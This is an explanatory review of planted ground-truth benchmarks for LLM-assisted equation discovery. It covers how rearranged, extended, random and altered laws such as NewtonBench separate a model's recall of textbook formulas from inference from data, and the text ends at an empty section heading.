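# Planted ground-truth benchmarks: testing whether LLM-assisted methods infer from data or recall what they know

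## Recall, prior knowledge and inference from data

Equation discovery is the search for a formula that explains a set of measurements. Computer programs have attempted it for decades, and since about 2024 researchers have used large language models for part of the work. The text these models train on contains most of the well-known formulas of science, so a model that produces the right formula may have recalled it rather than inferred it from the data. A planted ground-truth benchmark is one way to avoid this problem. The tester makes up a formula, generates data from it, and checks whether the method can recover the formula without being shown it.

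Suppose a model receives a table with columns named mass 1, mass 2, distance and force, and a request for the formula behind the force column. It returns Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The answer is right, but it is weak evidence that the model used the rows. The model would probably have returned the same answer if given only the four column names. Checking the fit doesn't help either, because if the rows come from Newton's law, a remembered formula fits them exactly as well as an inferred one. For this reason, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat memory as a central difficulty in evaluating scientific agents in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*

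Suppose the tester had generated the force column with r^1.5 in place of r². Doubling the distance would then cut the force by a factor of about 2.8, instead of the 4 that Newton's law gives. A method that works from the numbers should return an exponent of 1.5, while one that relies on the column names will still return 2.

A small experiment hints at how much variable names might matter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments of its orbit. For ten of these, the prompt also gave the strength of the gravitational force, labelled "outcome", and the models had to fill in the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, though all three models could surely have written down Newton's law on request. The missing label may not fully explain the poor predictions,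 because the experiment had no matching run with the column labelled as force, and writing out 450 numbers is itself difficult.

### Symbolic regression with a language model in it

Symbolic regression is the search for an explicit formula that fits a table of numbers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A-SR*, state it as a minimisation over two unknowns:

minimise L( f(x; θ), y ) over f and θ

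Here x stands for the input columns, y for the target column and L for the prediction error. The structure f is the shape of the formula, for instance "a constant times a product of masses over a power of distance", and θ stands for the constants. Once the structure is fixed, a standard numerical optimiser can usually find good constants. Finding the structure is harder because the number of possible expressions grows rapidly as variables and operators are added. Older programs keep a population of formulas, mutate and recombine them, and retain those that fit, without using any information about what the variables mean.

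A language model can bring prior knowledge to the search for a formula, which is the reason for adding one. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later work most often builds on or competes with. The prompt describes the scientific problem and the variables, and shows a couple of earlier formulas that did well. The model replies with new candidates, written as short Python functions with the constants left blank. An optimiser fits the constants to the data, and the program scores each candidate by its squared error. The program stores good candidates and draws on them for the examples in the next prompt. Shojaee and colleagues ran this loop about 2,500 times per problem, while the conventional programs they compared it with ran for more than two million iterations and mostly did worse.

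They also tested the method with parts removed on one of their problems, an invented oscillator. The full method reached a normalised mean squared error (NMSE) of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. NMSE is the squared prediction error divided by the variation of the target around its mean, so a method that always guesses the mean scores 1. When the model had to write the constants itself, without an optimiser, the error rose to 0.38. Removing the description of the problem and its variables also increased the error considerably. The full method's score therefore depends heavily on the optimiser, which contains no scientific knowledge, and on the description, which contains no data.

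*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several other divisions of labour, including the four below. In each of the four, a numerical program fits the constants.

| Set-up | Plans the search | Writes the formulas | Decides which survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation author | language model | language model | numerical criteria |
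| Candidate decider | language model | search program | language model |
| Search controller | language model | search program | numerical criteria |
| No language model | fixed settings | search program | numerical criteria |

"The method recovered the formula" means something different in each row. In the first row, the model must have written the right structure at some point, while in the third it may only have suggested including exponentials in the search.

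### Three sources of success

A model can reach a right answer by recalling the formula, or a recognisable version of it, from training, in which case it doesn't need the data. It can also draw on a domain prior, meaning general knowledge of the field that makes some formulas more likely than others before any data are seen. Somebody who has forgotten Newton's law of gravitation may still expect the force to grow with both masses and to fall off as some power of distance, which leaves little more than an exponent to find. Or the model can infer the formula from the observations. A single run can combine all three. Using a domain prior is legitimate, because scientists bring one to a new problem and it is what makes a language model worth including.

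Bayes' rule gives a compact way to keep the sources apart. For a formula f and data D,

P(f | D) ∝ P(f) × P(D | f)

Belief in a formula after seeing the data is proportional to the belief held beforehand (the prior) times the probability that the formula would have produced those data (the likelihood). *LLM-Prior* (2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads in eight of ten tosses. The most probable bias towards heads is 0.8 for someone who starts with no opinion about the coin, and 0.667 for someone who starts with a moderate belief that it is fair.

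A model that can recall a known law starts with a strong prior for it. If a model's prior odds are 999 to 1 for Newton's inverse-square law over a 1.5-power law, but the table comes from the 1.5-power law and is noisy enough that each row is only ten times more probable under that law than under Newton's, three rows bring the odds to about even. Six rows bring them to roughly 1,000 to 1 for the true law. A method that updates its prior correctly can therefore overcome a strong one, given enough data. If the table comes from Newton's law instead, the data only raise the odds already in its favour. The method then outputs the inverse-square law whether it weighed the rows or ignored them, so its output can't show which it did.

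Data can't overcome a prior of zero. In a method where the language model writes the candidates, a structure it never proposes effectively has a prior of zero, because the optimiser can only fit the candidates it receives. This may explain a result in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. Methods in which the model wrote the formulas were close to perfect on standard scientific forms but did far worse on unusual ones, such as a bacterial growth law with odd temperature and acidity terms. Unusual formulas also tend to be complicated, so difficulty could account for some of the gap. Against this explanation, the search controller coped with both kinds on an equivalent computing budget.

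It is unsettled how closely language models follow Bayes' rule when they combine prior knowledge with data. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five models on numerical prediction and found that all five used knowledge evoked by the variable names. Four of them combined it with the examples in the prompt in a way consistent with Bayesian updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which used a wider set of tasks, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a prompt. This disagreement matters little for benchmark design, because researchers can use the rule to sort the possible explanations of a success even if nothing inside the model computes it.

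### What it means to use the data

A tester cannot observe these sources directly, so needs a definition based on behaviour. A method uses the data if it returns formula f on data generated from f, and formula g on data generated from g, while everything else stays fixed, including the variable names, problem description, model, settings and search budget. A change in output alone is not evidence that the method uses the data, because language models are partly random and can return different formulas for the same table.

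Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, ran an early version of this test. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 estimate quantities such as the price of a used car from up to three features, with as many as 100 solved examples in the prompt. One set-up used the real names and prices, a second replaced the names with neutral labels, a third kept the names but replaced the prices with random numbers, and a fourth gave no examples. Estimates were worst with the random prices, and they got worse as the number of examples grew. A model relying on the names alone would have ignored the fake prices, so these models were using the examples. They also did better with real names than with neutral labels, and Nafar and colleagues conclude that learning and retrieval lie on a spectrum. However, random prices contain no relationship to find, so they can show that the output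 depends on the data but not that it depends on them correctly. A planted formula can test for both, because every altered table has a right answer.

"Uses the data" is a weaker claim than "reasons about the data". Imagine that for the gravity table a model always proposes

F = k · m₁ᵃ · m₂ᵇ / rᶜ

with k, a, b and c left blank. The optimiser returns c = 2 on Newton's table and c = 1.5 on the altered one. The method as a whole passes the test, and rightly so. The language model wrote the same line both times and may never have received a single row.

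In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) test how many planted formulas can be recovered without a language model. Their 129 tasks come from a benchmark that adds invented terms to established scientific mechanisms so that nobody can look up the complete formula. They searched over a fixed list of generic pieces (powers, sines, exponentials, simple products) without using the meaning of the variables. By a criterion that allows 1% error, the search solved 78% of the tasks, compared with 64% for the best published result they list from a method with a language model. Those two figures come from different experiments, but Yao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison that changed only the source of candidates and kept the data, fitting and selection rules the same. Adding the language model's suggestions to the fixed list rarely made new tasks solvable. A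 new formula can consist entirely of familiar pieces, so success on a planted formula may show that a method fitted the data without showing what the language model contributed.

A model can also learn to predict from data without learning the underlying law. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model from scratch on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. It had no prior knowledge to recall, so its accuracy came from the data. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This produced a different nonsensical force law for each of five data samples. One included the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. These results are a reason to score the formula as well as the predictions.

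### Where the altered task comes from

For language models, the idea of changing a familiar task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong goes back to Wu, Qiu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a background rule in each. For example, addition moved from base 10 to other bases, a Python-like language counted list positions from one instead of zero, and the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares. The procedure for solving each task stayed the same, so a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions.

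GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 10 with 98 to 100% accuracy, depending on whether the prompt told it to think step by step, but its accuracy in base 9 was only 23 to 39%. In a separate check, it correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, which suggests that it mostly understood the altered rule. Sixteen solved examples raised its base-9 addition accuracy to 88%, still below its base-10 accuracy. Across the suite, the models scored above chance on most altered tasks but clearly below their scores on the originals. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum rather than forming a dichotomy.

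GPT-4's low score in base 9 is hard to explain by the length of the sums. Sums in a smaller base run to more digits on average, so base 8 should be harder than base 9. Yet without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Unlike base 9, base 8 is common in computing. Wu and colleagues concede that they could not fully equalise difficulty, so base 9 might still be harder for another reason.

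These scores come from a model from early 2023, but later benchmarks have reused the design. Shojaee and colleagues saw their method solve standard physics problems suspiciously fast and, citing the risk of recitation, built oscillators and growth laws that no textbook contains. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) combined rearranged versions of known physical equations with synthetic ones. Huang and colleagues give the gravity law with r^1.5 as an example from a benchmark called NewtonBench. Equation discovery changes the test in an important way, because the method has to find the planted law, whereas Wu and colleagues told the model the altered rule and asked it to apply it.

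Inferring a law from data when it differs from the published one is still hard for models in late 2026. Huang and colleagues took published formulas from 118 research problems, altered the structure of each, and let fourteen models query a simulator that ran on the altered law. The models recovered the published part of the altered law 92% of the time when all of them could recite the original formula without data, and 61% of the time when none could. They recovered the complete altered law 12 to 13% of the time, regardless of how well known the original was. GPT-6, the best of the fourteen, reached 42%. On an altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all fourteen models returned the published form and none found the full law.

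## Writing formulas that no textbook contains

For years the standard test set in symbolic regression was 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark collected for a search program they published in 2020. Each problem is a table of numbers generated from one equation, such as the one for the energy of an oscillator or the electric potential near a dipole. The set was a fair test for conventional search programs, which have no prior exposure to the equations. But the training data of language models very probably contains them many times, with the usual variable names and derivations.

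*LLM-SRBench* used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to propose formulas over many iterations, both for the Feynman problems and for new problems written for the benchmark. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply within the first few iterations, and the formulas came structurally much closer to the right answer than on the new problems. The paper interprets the sudden drop as a sign of memorisation, since a real search should improve gradually. But a search also solves easy problems early, and many Feynman equations are short products and ratios.

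*LLM-ACES* (2026) adds better evidence, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B. At each of 100 iterations, the prompt contained the best formula so far and its error, and the model proposed new candidates. It reached near-perfect fits after a few iterations and exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations. A handful of error scores carries little information about a formula's shape, so most of the shape probably came from the model's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether the model knew the equation itself or only had a general sense of what physics formulas look like.

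A tester can avoid the textbook answer by rearranging a known equation, adding an invented term to one, generating a formula at random, or writing one by hand. Prior knowledge can still affect the result with each method, but in a different way.

### Rearranging a known equation

Half of *LLM-SRBench*, called LSR-Transform, consists of 111 rearranged Feynman equations. The idea is to make one of the inputs the new target and solve the equation for it. One of the originals gives the energy of an oscillator:

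E = ¼ · m · (ω² + ω₀²) · x²

Here m is a mass, ω and ω₀ are angular frequencies and x is an amplitude. To make ω the target, multiply both sides by 4 and divide by m·x²:

ω² + ω₀² = 4E / (m · x²)

Then subtract ω₀² and take the square root:

ω = √( 4E / (m · x²) − ω₀² )

The tester only has to swap two columns of the data, E and ω, to make the new problem. Suppose one row has m = 2, ω = 3, ω₀ = 4 and x = 1, which gives E = 12.5. In the original problem, the method receives the first four numbers and has to predict E. In the new problem, it receives E, m, ω₀ and x and has to predict ω, which is √(25 − 16) = 3. A method that returns the familiar energy formula now gets the wrong answer.

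The developers used a computer algebra program to do this for the inputs of all 100 equations, which produced 471 candidates. The program could not solve 53 of them, leaving 418. The developers then removed 307 for being too long, measuring length by the number of nodes in the expression tree. (The formula k·x² has five nodes: k, x, 2 and the two operators.) They kept the new formulas about as long as the originals, hoping that the difficulty would come from unfamiliarity. GPT-4o wrote a new description for each problem.

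They also say they excluded any problem Llama-3.1-8B could solve by direct sampling without data. However, 418 minus 307 is 111, so the published counts leave no problems for this check to have removed, and it is unclear what effect the check had.

LSR-Transform has a weakness as a test of inference from data because a model can rearrange a formula it remembers. A model that remembers the energy formula can derive the expression for ω in the three lines above without looking at the data. *A-SR*, which uses the benchmark, warns that transformed equations can keep recognisable algebraic motifs and that the task descriptions can still provide useful prior information.

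Rearranging can also turn a sensible question into an odd one. An engineer might reasonably ask what mass would store a given amount of energy, but the developers concede that the formula for ω, a square root of a difference, has no intuitive physical meaning.

### Adding an invented term

The other half of the benchmark, LSR-Synth, keeps part of a known model and adds something that does not belong to it. A typical problem concerns the concentration A of a chemical during a reaction:

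dA/dt = −k · A² + k_z · A² / (1 + β · A⁴)

The first term is standard second-order kinetics, in which the reaction rate is proportional to the square of the concentration. The second term is invented. At low concentrations it behaves like k_z·A², so a method could absorb it into the first term by adjusting k. It peaks where β·A⁴ = 1 and then fades roughly as 1/A². The textbook term alone therefore fits well at low concentrations and fails at higher ones, so the data have to cover the region around the peak for the problem to test anything.

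The construction starts with GPT-4o. For each of four subjects (reaction kinetics, population growth, oscillators, and stress in materials) the developers asked it for a list of well-known terms and a list of novel ones, and combined terms from both. Several checks followed:

1. A numerical solver had to produce a stable solution that neither diverged nor stayed constant.
2. GPT-4o judged whether the complete expression was novel for that scientific problem.
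3. The resulting curve had to differ from those of the existing problems.
4. Two subject experts looked at the formulas and plots and judged whether they were plausible.

The developers drew the constants at random from scientifically reasonable ranges and generated 5,000 points per problem.

The paper reports 128 problems: 36 in chemistry, 24 in biology, 43 in physics and 25 in materials science. Its printed list has 44 in physics, as does the later snapshot that Yao and colleagues used, which is why some papers report results on 129.

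This list is less varied than the total suggests. In chemistry, 35 of the 36 formulas combine one or two of four standard terms (−kA, −kA², −k√A and a decaying −kA·exp(−k_s·t)) with one of seven invented terms. This recipe allows 70 formulas, and the benchmark contains half of them. The term sin(log(A + 1)) appears in eight problems. The remaining formula has a nested root that looks complicated but simplifies to a constant times a power of A.

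Some of the biology problems even coincide. Three of them, numbered BPG1, BPG7 and BPG9, look different on the page, but multiplying out the brackets turns each into

dP/dt = a · P − b · P² + c · P^0.33

with different constants. A scoring rule that ignores constants would treat them as one problem. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a competing benchmark about surfaces, criticises the whole of *LLM-SRBench* on similar grounds, calling its tasks structural variations of a limited set of formula families. This does not make any single problem invalid, but it does mean that 129 successes and failures are worth fewer than 129 independent observations.

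### What the benchmark found in 2025

The original experiments used three models, now old and weak: Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The developers combined each with three discovery methods, allowing 1,000 model calls per problem. They also ran a data-blind baseline, in which the model proposed formulas from the description alone and an optimiser fitted the constants. The table gives the best symbolic accuracy in each group of problems, which is the share of problems where the formula had the right structure, whatever its constants.

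| Problems | Best method with data | Best data-blind run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSR-Transform | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| LSR-Synth, chemistry | 11.1% | 0% |
| LSR-Synth, biology | 25.3% | 0% |
| LSR-Synth, physics | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| LSR-Synth, materials science | 28.1% | 0% |

The 28.1% that the paper gives as the best result on LSR-Synth is for materials science only. Across all four subjects, the best single combination of method and model averages about 13.5%, weighted by the number of problems.

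The low data-blind scores are mildly reassuring because they show that these models usually could not write down the answer from the description alone. But the scores probably understate what memory could do, because the baseline samples five formulas per problem according to the listed settings, far fewer than the other methods could try. They also don't apply to newer models, which know more and are much better at algebra.

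LSR-Transform rearranges the Feynman equations to make them harder to recall. Averaged over all combinations of method and model, scores on it were well below those on the original Feynman problems of the same length, even for formulas with no more than 15 nodes. Length therefore can't explain the gap. Memory might explain it, since the rearrangement changes only which variable stands alone on the left. But two formulas with the same number of nodes can differ in difficulty. A product of four variables is easier to find than a square root of a difference, because a search can get the product right one factor at a time.

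Testing a program with no memory of physics on both the original and the rearranged equations could have helped show whether the rearranged ones are harder in themselves. The developers ran such a program, a conventional search program called PySR, on LSR-Transform. It predicted the numbers within 10% on 57% of problems, more than any method with a language model. They report no matching run on the original Feynman set.

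Small models have made only modest progress on LSR-Transform. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, reached 34.2% by continuing to train Llama-3.1-8B during the search. Numerical scores on LSR-Synth have risen much further, but Yao and colleagues found in their library experiment that a search without a language model can solve most of that benchmark by the same measure.

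### Drawing formulas at random

Both halves of LLM-SRBench begin with known science. A tester can avoid known science altogether by drawing the formula from a grammar, which is a set of variables and functions with rules for combining them. A small grammar might have this rule:

formula → variable, or constant, or formula ∘ formula, or g(formula)

The symbol ∘ stands for +, −, × or ÷, and g for sin, exp, log or √. To draw a formula, the program starts with one empty slot and fills it by choosing among the four options at random. Suppose it chooses a product. That creates two new slots. The left one becomes the variable x₁ and the right one becomes exp of a further slot, which in turn becomes a constant times x₂. With a constant in front, the result is

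y = c₁ · x₁ · exp(c₂ · x₂)

The program then draws the constants, say c₁ = 1.7 and c₂ = −0.6, samples values of x₁ and x₂, and computes y.

This is the law of exponential decay, with x₁ as the starting amount and x₂ as time. Short random formulas quite often turn out to be famous ones, so a random draw is not automatically new. A long random formula is unlikely to be in any textbook, because the number of possible formulas grows steeply with length. With three variables, the four arithmetic operators and no functions or constants, there are 25,920 ways to write a formula with three operators and about 1.2 billion ways to write one with six, although many of these are the same function written differently.

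A raw grammar produces many unusable formulas, which the tester has to reject. Some simplify to constants, such as x₁ − x₁ + 3. Others simplify to shorter formulas, as log(exp(x₂)) does to x₂, so the tester should measure a formula's length after simplifying it. A root such as √(x₁ − 10) has no real value if x₁ runs from 0 to 5. In x₁ + 0.00001·sin(x₂), the second variable has so little effect that no method could find it in noisy data.

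Duplicates are harder to spot because formulas with the same structure can look different. For example, x₁·(x₂ + 3.5) and 2·x₁·x₂ + 0.4·x₁ are both a constant times x₁·x₂ plus another constant times x₁. *L2G-SR* (2026) detects such cases by replacing the constants with placeholders and rewriting each formula in a standard form. It uses this check to exclude *LLM-SRBench* formulas from its training data.

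A formula can also be valid and unique but much too easy to recover. Giobergia and Savelli address this problem for student exam datasets in *Differentiable Synthetic Dataset Generation for Non-Trivial Regression Tasks*. They adjust the input values until linear regression explains almost none of the variation in the target, while a random forest (a standard flexible predictor) still explains about 93%. They choose the target values first and fit the inputs to them through a frozen neural network, so there is no explicit formula to recover. But a tester who generates formulas from a grammar can still use the criterion by discarding any formula that a linear model already fits.

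Random generation is easy to run at very large scale. The benchmark in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) contains 148,102 equations built from randomly selected operators. In *EvoMO-SR*, Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026) supplemented LSR-Synth with four datasets made from randomly generated equations, because they wanted a further test that memory could not help with. Their method had lower errors than LLM-SR on all four, so its advantage over LLM-SR doesn't depend on familiar scientific terms.

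The same scale creates a new kind of leak. Of the 148,102 equations, 147,590 are used to train a language model and the other 512 to test it. A model trained this way has not seen the test formulas, but it has learned which operators the generator uses most and how it usually combines them, which gives it a very good prior over the grammar. A tester who uses a public generator may therefore be testing a model on a distribution it was trained on.

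Random formulas also have no scientific meaning. The columns are called x₁ and x₂, so a model's knowledge of chemistry is useless. One partial remedy is to make the grammar imitate science. *L2G-SR* draws the number of nodes and the operators with frequencies taken partly from the Feynman equations and partly from formulas that earlier programs proposed during their searches. The resulting formulas look more like real equations, which also makes them easier to guess for a model that has learned what real equations usually look like.

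### Five differential equations written by hand

A person can write formulas that are new and still make scientific sense. The oscillators and growth laws in LLM-SR were an early example. Du, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PDESR*, did the same for partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes in space and time. Their method recovered all 23 of the well-known equations they tested it on from clean data. Since a language model may have memorised those, they added five equations of their own.

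One describes a morphogen, a chemical that guides the growth of an embryo:

u_t = 0.1 · u_xx − u / (0.5 + u) + exp(−x²)

The left side is the rate at which the concentration u changes over time. On the right, the first term is diffusion, the second is absorption by an enzyme that saturates at high concentrations (Michaelis–Menten kinetics), and the third is a source concentrated around x = 0. Specialists would recognize each part, but Du and colleagues say their equations do not appear in these exact forms in standard textbooks.

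| Invented system | Unusual ingredient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals foraging on uneven ground | a cosine of position inside a derivative | partial |
| Morphogen in an embryo | a saturating fraction and a local source | exact |
| Patterns in a laser-driven optical medium | −u³ + u⁵ with a fourth derivative | partial |
| Traffic at a narrowing road | a tanh bottleneck and the ratio u_x / u | failed |
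| Predators following prey | movement along the slope of the prey's density | exact |

For the morphogen, the method returned 1.9887u / (1 + 1.9847u) as the absorption term. Dividing top and bottom by 1.9847 gives about 1.002u / (0.504 + u), which is the planted term with small errors in the constants. "Partial" means the method found at least half of the terms. That standard is generous, because it includes the optical problem, where the method missed the fifth power and gave the cubic term the wrong sign.

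None of the four comparison programs recovered any of the five, but the prompts make this much weaker evidence for the language model than it would otherwise be. For the morphogen, the prompt asked for an equation describing diffusion "from a localized Gaussian source with Michaelis-Menten absorption", which names all three terms. A student who knew the vocabulary could write down the right structure without any data, leaving only the constants to fit. The prompt for the predators likewise described them as "migrating toward prey density gradients".

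Du and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They argue that some of the comparison programs could not have used the hints anyway, because they choose from a fixed list of terms and can't adjust constants inside a term, such as the width of the source. They count the ability to turn a verbal hint into a formula as an advantage of their method, and it is one for a scientist who already has a good verbal theory. But the morphogen result is then mainly evidence that the method can translate a description into a formula and fit it, and only weak evidence that it can discover a structure from data.

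The hints were also not sufficient. The method failed on the traffic data even though the prompt mentioned the bottleneck and the "relative gradient". Du and colleagues attribute this to the steep shock waves in the data, which made the constants hard to fit even for a correct structure.

### Realism, difficulty and leakage

The choice between these constructions depends mostly on what the tester wants to learn about the language model.

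| Construction | Realism | Control of difficulty | Where prior knowledge gets in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rearranged law | real physics, sometimes an odd question | length kept close to the original | recalling the law and solving it for the new target |
| Known law with an invented term | plausible | limited by the stock of terms | the known part, and invented terms that are easy to guess |
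| Random draw | little or none | direct, through size, operators and variables | short formulas that happen to be famous, or training on the same generator |
| Written by hand | high | the writer's judgement | the wording of the description |

Random formulas are the best way to test whether a method can infer structure from numbers alone, because the tester can set the difficulty exactly and draw a new set for every test. They can't test whether a method can combine scientific knowledge with data, because no scientific knowledge applies to them. That test requires a formula with a meaningful context, which always reveals something about the formula.

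Keeping formulas realistic also limits how novel they can be. Yao and colleagues point out that LSR-Synth problems are full of ordinary powers, exponentials and sines because they have to be plausible, stable and solvable. They distinguish whether a complete formula has appeared before, whether its parts are already in the search space, and whether a program can find the right combination within its budget. LSR-Synth mainly controls the first. A benchmark could also use unusual parts, but experts would then be more likely to reject its formulas as implausible.

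Any published set of fixed formulas can end up in the training data of later models, so an old benchmark can't guarantee novelty for a new model. The appendix of *LLM-SRBench* prints the LSR-Synth equations and the data are available online, so the equations may well be in the training data of models trained since 2025. A tester who uses a random grammar can publish the rules and keep the drawn formulas secret. Hand-written problems take a lot of work to replace, so testers are more tempted to keep using them after they leak.

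### When the same model invents a term and judges its novelty

LSR-Synth has a more specific weakness. GPT-4o both generated the "novel" terms and evaluated their novelty. The two experts checked that the formulas were plausible, not that they were novel. When prompted for a new term in reaction kinetics, GPT-4o will, almost by definition, produce one to which it assigns fairly high probability in that setting. Other language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may try the same variations when the standard terms fail to fit. A success would then owe more to these shared tendencies than to the data.

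The printed equations suggest that GPT-4o tends to reuse certain forms. About 30 of the 129, spread across chemistry, biology and physics, contain a quantity raised to the power 0.33. The seven invented chemistry terms include both sin(log(A + 1)) and cos(log(A + 1)). Some of the inventions are also close to existing science. Fractional powers have long been used in models of growth, and von Bertalanffy's classic equation for animal growth has body mass to the power 2/3.

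The 2025 results offer some evidence against a large effect. If language models tended to produce the invented terms without data, the data-blind runs should have found some of them. Those runs scored zero in three of the four subjects, and the best run in physics scored 4.5%, or two problems out of 44. Models from GPT-4o's family also had no clear advantage. With LLM-SR as the method, GPT-4o-mini beat Llama-3.1-8B in chemistry, physics and materials science but lost in biology. GPT-3.5-turbo, also from OpenAI, scored zero in three subjects.

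These results don't settle the matter, because a habit can help without producing the whole answer at the first attempt. In a search with 1,000 calls, the habit helps even if it only leads the model to try the right kind of term a little earlier than a neutral program would. A direct check would give several other models the request GPT-4o received and count how often they produce the planted terms. A tester building a new set could avoid the problem by drawing the extra term from a random grammar, attaching it to a known law, and leaving the judgement of novelty to specialists and a literature search.

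## Altering known laws

Rearranged, extended and random formulas are meant to leave the model with nothing useful to recall. A tester can instead set up a familiar problem in which the remembered answer is wrong, keeping the textbook setting and variable names and changing only the rule that generates the numbers. Wu and colleagues' addition and chess tasks work this way, as does the gravity law with r^1.5.

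Altering a known law makes it easier to recognize recall in a method's wrong answers. A wrong answer on a random formula usually gives no clue to its cause, but a method that receives data from the r^1.5 law and returns r² has made exactly the error that memory would produce. The Beer–Lambert result from Huang and colleagues, in which every model returned the published form, is a clear case. An accuracy score counts r² and, say, a logarithm of r as the same failure, so a tester has to record separately how often the submitted formula is the original law.

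A well-chosen alteration makes one law wrong but leaves general knowledge intact. Under the r^1.5 law, the force still grows with both masses and falls off with distance, so general knowledge of physics still helps. Under a law such as F = G′ · (m₁² + m₂²) · r², the force grows with distance and doesn't vanish when one mass is zero. A model that fails on that law may have relied on reasonable expectations about physics rather than a memorised formula.

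### NewtonBench

An earlier benchmark, *Gravity-Bench-v1*, already included some cases whose physics differs from the real world. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, built a whole benchmark out of altered laws. They took 12 laws of physics, and co-authors with a background in physics olympiads changed each one step by step. One of the three chains for gravity runs as follows:

| Version | Force between two masses |
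| --- | --- |
| Original | G · m₁ · m₂ / r² |
| Easy | G′ · m₁ · m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | G′ · (m₁ · m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | G′ · (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

The constant G′ takes whatever units keep the equation dimensionally consistent. No step may introduce a new variable or undo the step before it. Each of the 12 laws has three chains of three steps, which gives 108 altered laws.

Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses input values and receives the output of the law. In the other two, the law is one part of a simulated apparatus. For the speed of sound, the model sets the properties and temperature of a gas and the distance d to a wall, and the simulator returns the echo time t. Because t = 2d/v is known, the model can calculate the speed v from each reading, but it has to discover how v depends on the gas. In the complex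 version of each apparatus, the known equations involve more arithmetic.

A model can run ten rounds of experiments with up to 20 input settings in each, for at most 200 measurements. The measurements in the main experiment contain no noise. The instructions include a warning that the laws of this universe may differ from ours. At the end, the model submits its law as a short Python function, and a language model judges whether its structure is right, ignoring the constants.

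Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models, nearly all of them released in 2025. GPT-5 came first with 75.9% of laws recovered and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 65.4%, while the three models that don't reason at length before answering stayed below 10%. The breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows where the difficulty lies:

| Setting | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law alone | 96.5% | 86.8% | 69.4% |
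| Simple apparatus | 86.1% | 76.4% | 47.2% |
| Complex apparatus | 62.5% | 47.2% | 16.7% |

The textbook law is wrong in all nine cells, yet the scores range from 97% to 17%. So misleading recall can't be the main reason for the low scores, at least for this model. It usually found the new law when that law was simple and the readings were direct. The hard laws conflict with more of what a physicist would expect, though, so prior knowledge could still explain part of the drop along each row.

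The main results include no runs on the unaltered laws, so they don't measure how much the alteration lowered performance. The benchmark is also getting old. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran newer Gemini models on the full set of tasks in November 2026. Zheng and colleagues print all the altered laws in their appendix, so a recent model may have seen the altered gravity law with r^1.5 in its training data.

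### Why a model returns the textbook law

Zheng and colleagues show one run in which GPT-4.1 had to find the easy version of the gravity law. With both masses at 2, the simulator returned a force of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8. Doubling the distance divided the force by 2.83, which suggests an exponent of 1.5 for distance, not 2. GPT-4.1 collected more readings and then submitted the inverse-square law.

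In a second run, the same model had a Python interpreter. It divided the measured forces by the inverse-square predictions, found that the ratios weren't constant, tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, and submitted the correct law, with an exponent of 1.5. Its memory of Newton's law was the same in both runs, so GPT-4.1 most likely used the remembered formula in the first run because it couldn't do the arithmetic, rather than because it favored memory over the data.

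In one run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the planted law was Q = m · c^2.5 · ΔT, an altered version of the equation for the heat needed to warm an object. The model calculated that the textbook equation, Q = m · c · ΔT, did not fit. It then tried c² and (ΔT)², which didn't fit either. When it ran out of turns, it submitted the textbook equation it had already ruled out, calling it "the most straightforward and universally recognized form of this law". When a model returns a textbook law, we can therefore tell where the answer came from, but not why the model failed to find a better one.

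Those individual runs were picked as illustrations. In a broader check, *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on NewtonBench laws and changed only the procedure around the model. A program chose most of the measurements and estimated the exponents by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The model then gave the final law in response to a fresh prompt. On medium laws, with an interpreter available both with and without the new procedure, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 16.7% to 40.3%, and its measurements per run fell from 22.5 to 8.6. GPT-4.1's score rose from 37.5% to 43.1%.

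The gains are uneven. GPT-4.1-mini improved on four of the 12 laws, got worse on one and didn't change on seven, and none of the main comparisons reached the usual level of statistical significance. Still, the gains suggest that some failures on altered laws come from poor measurements and weak arithmetic. They don't rule out prior knowledge as a cause, because starting again with a fresh prompt may also have made the model less likely to stick with an early guess.

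### SciGame

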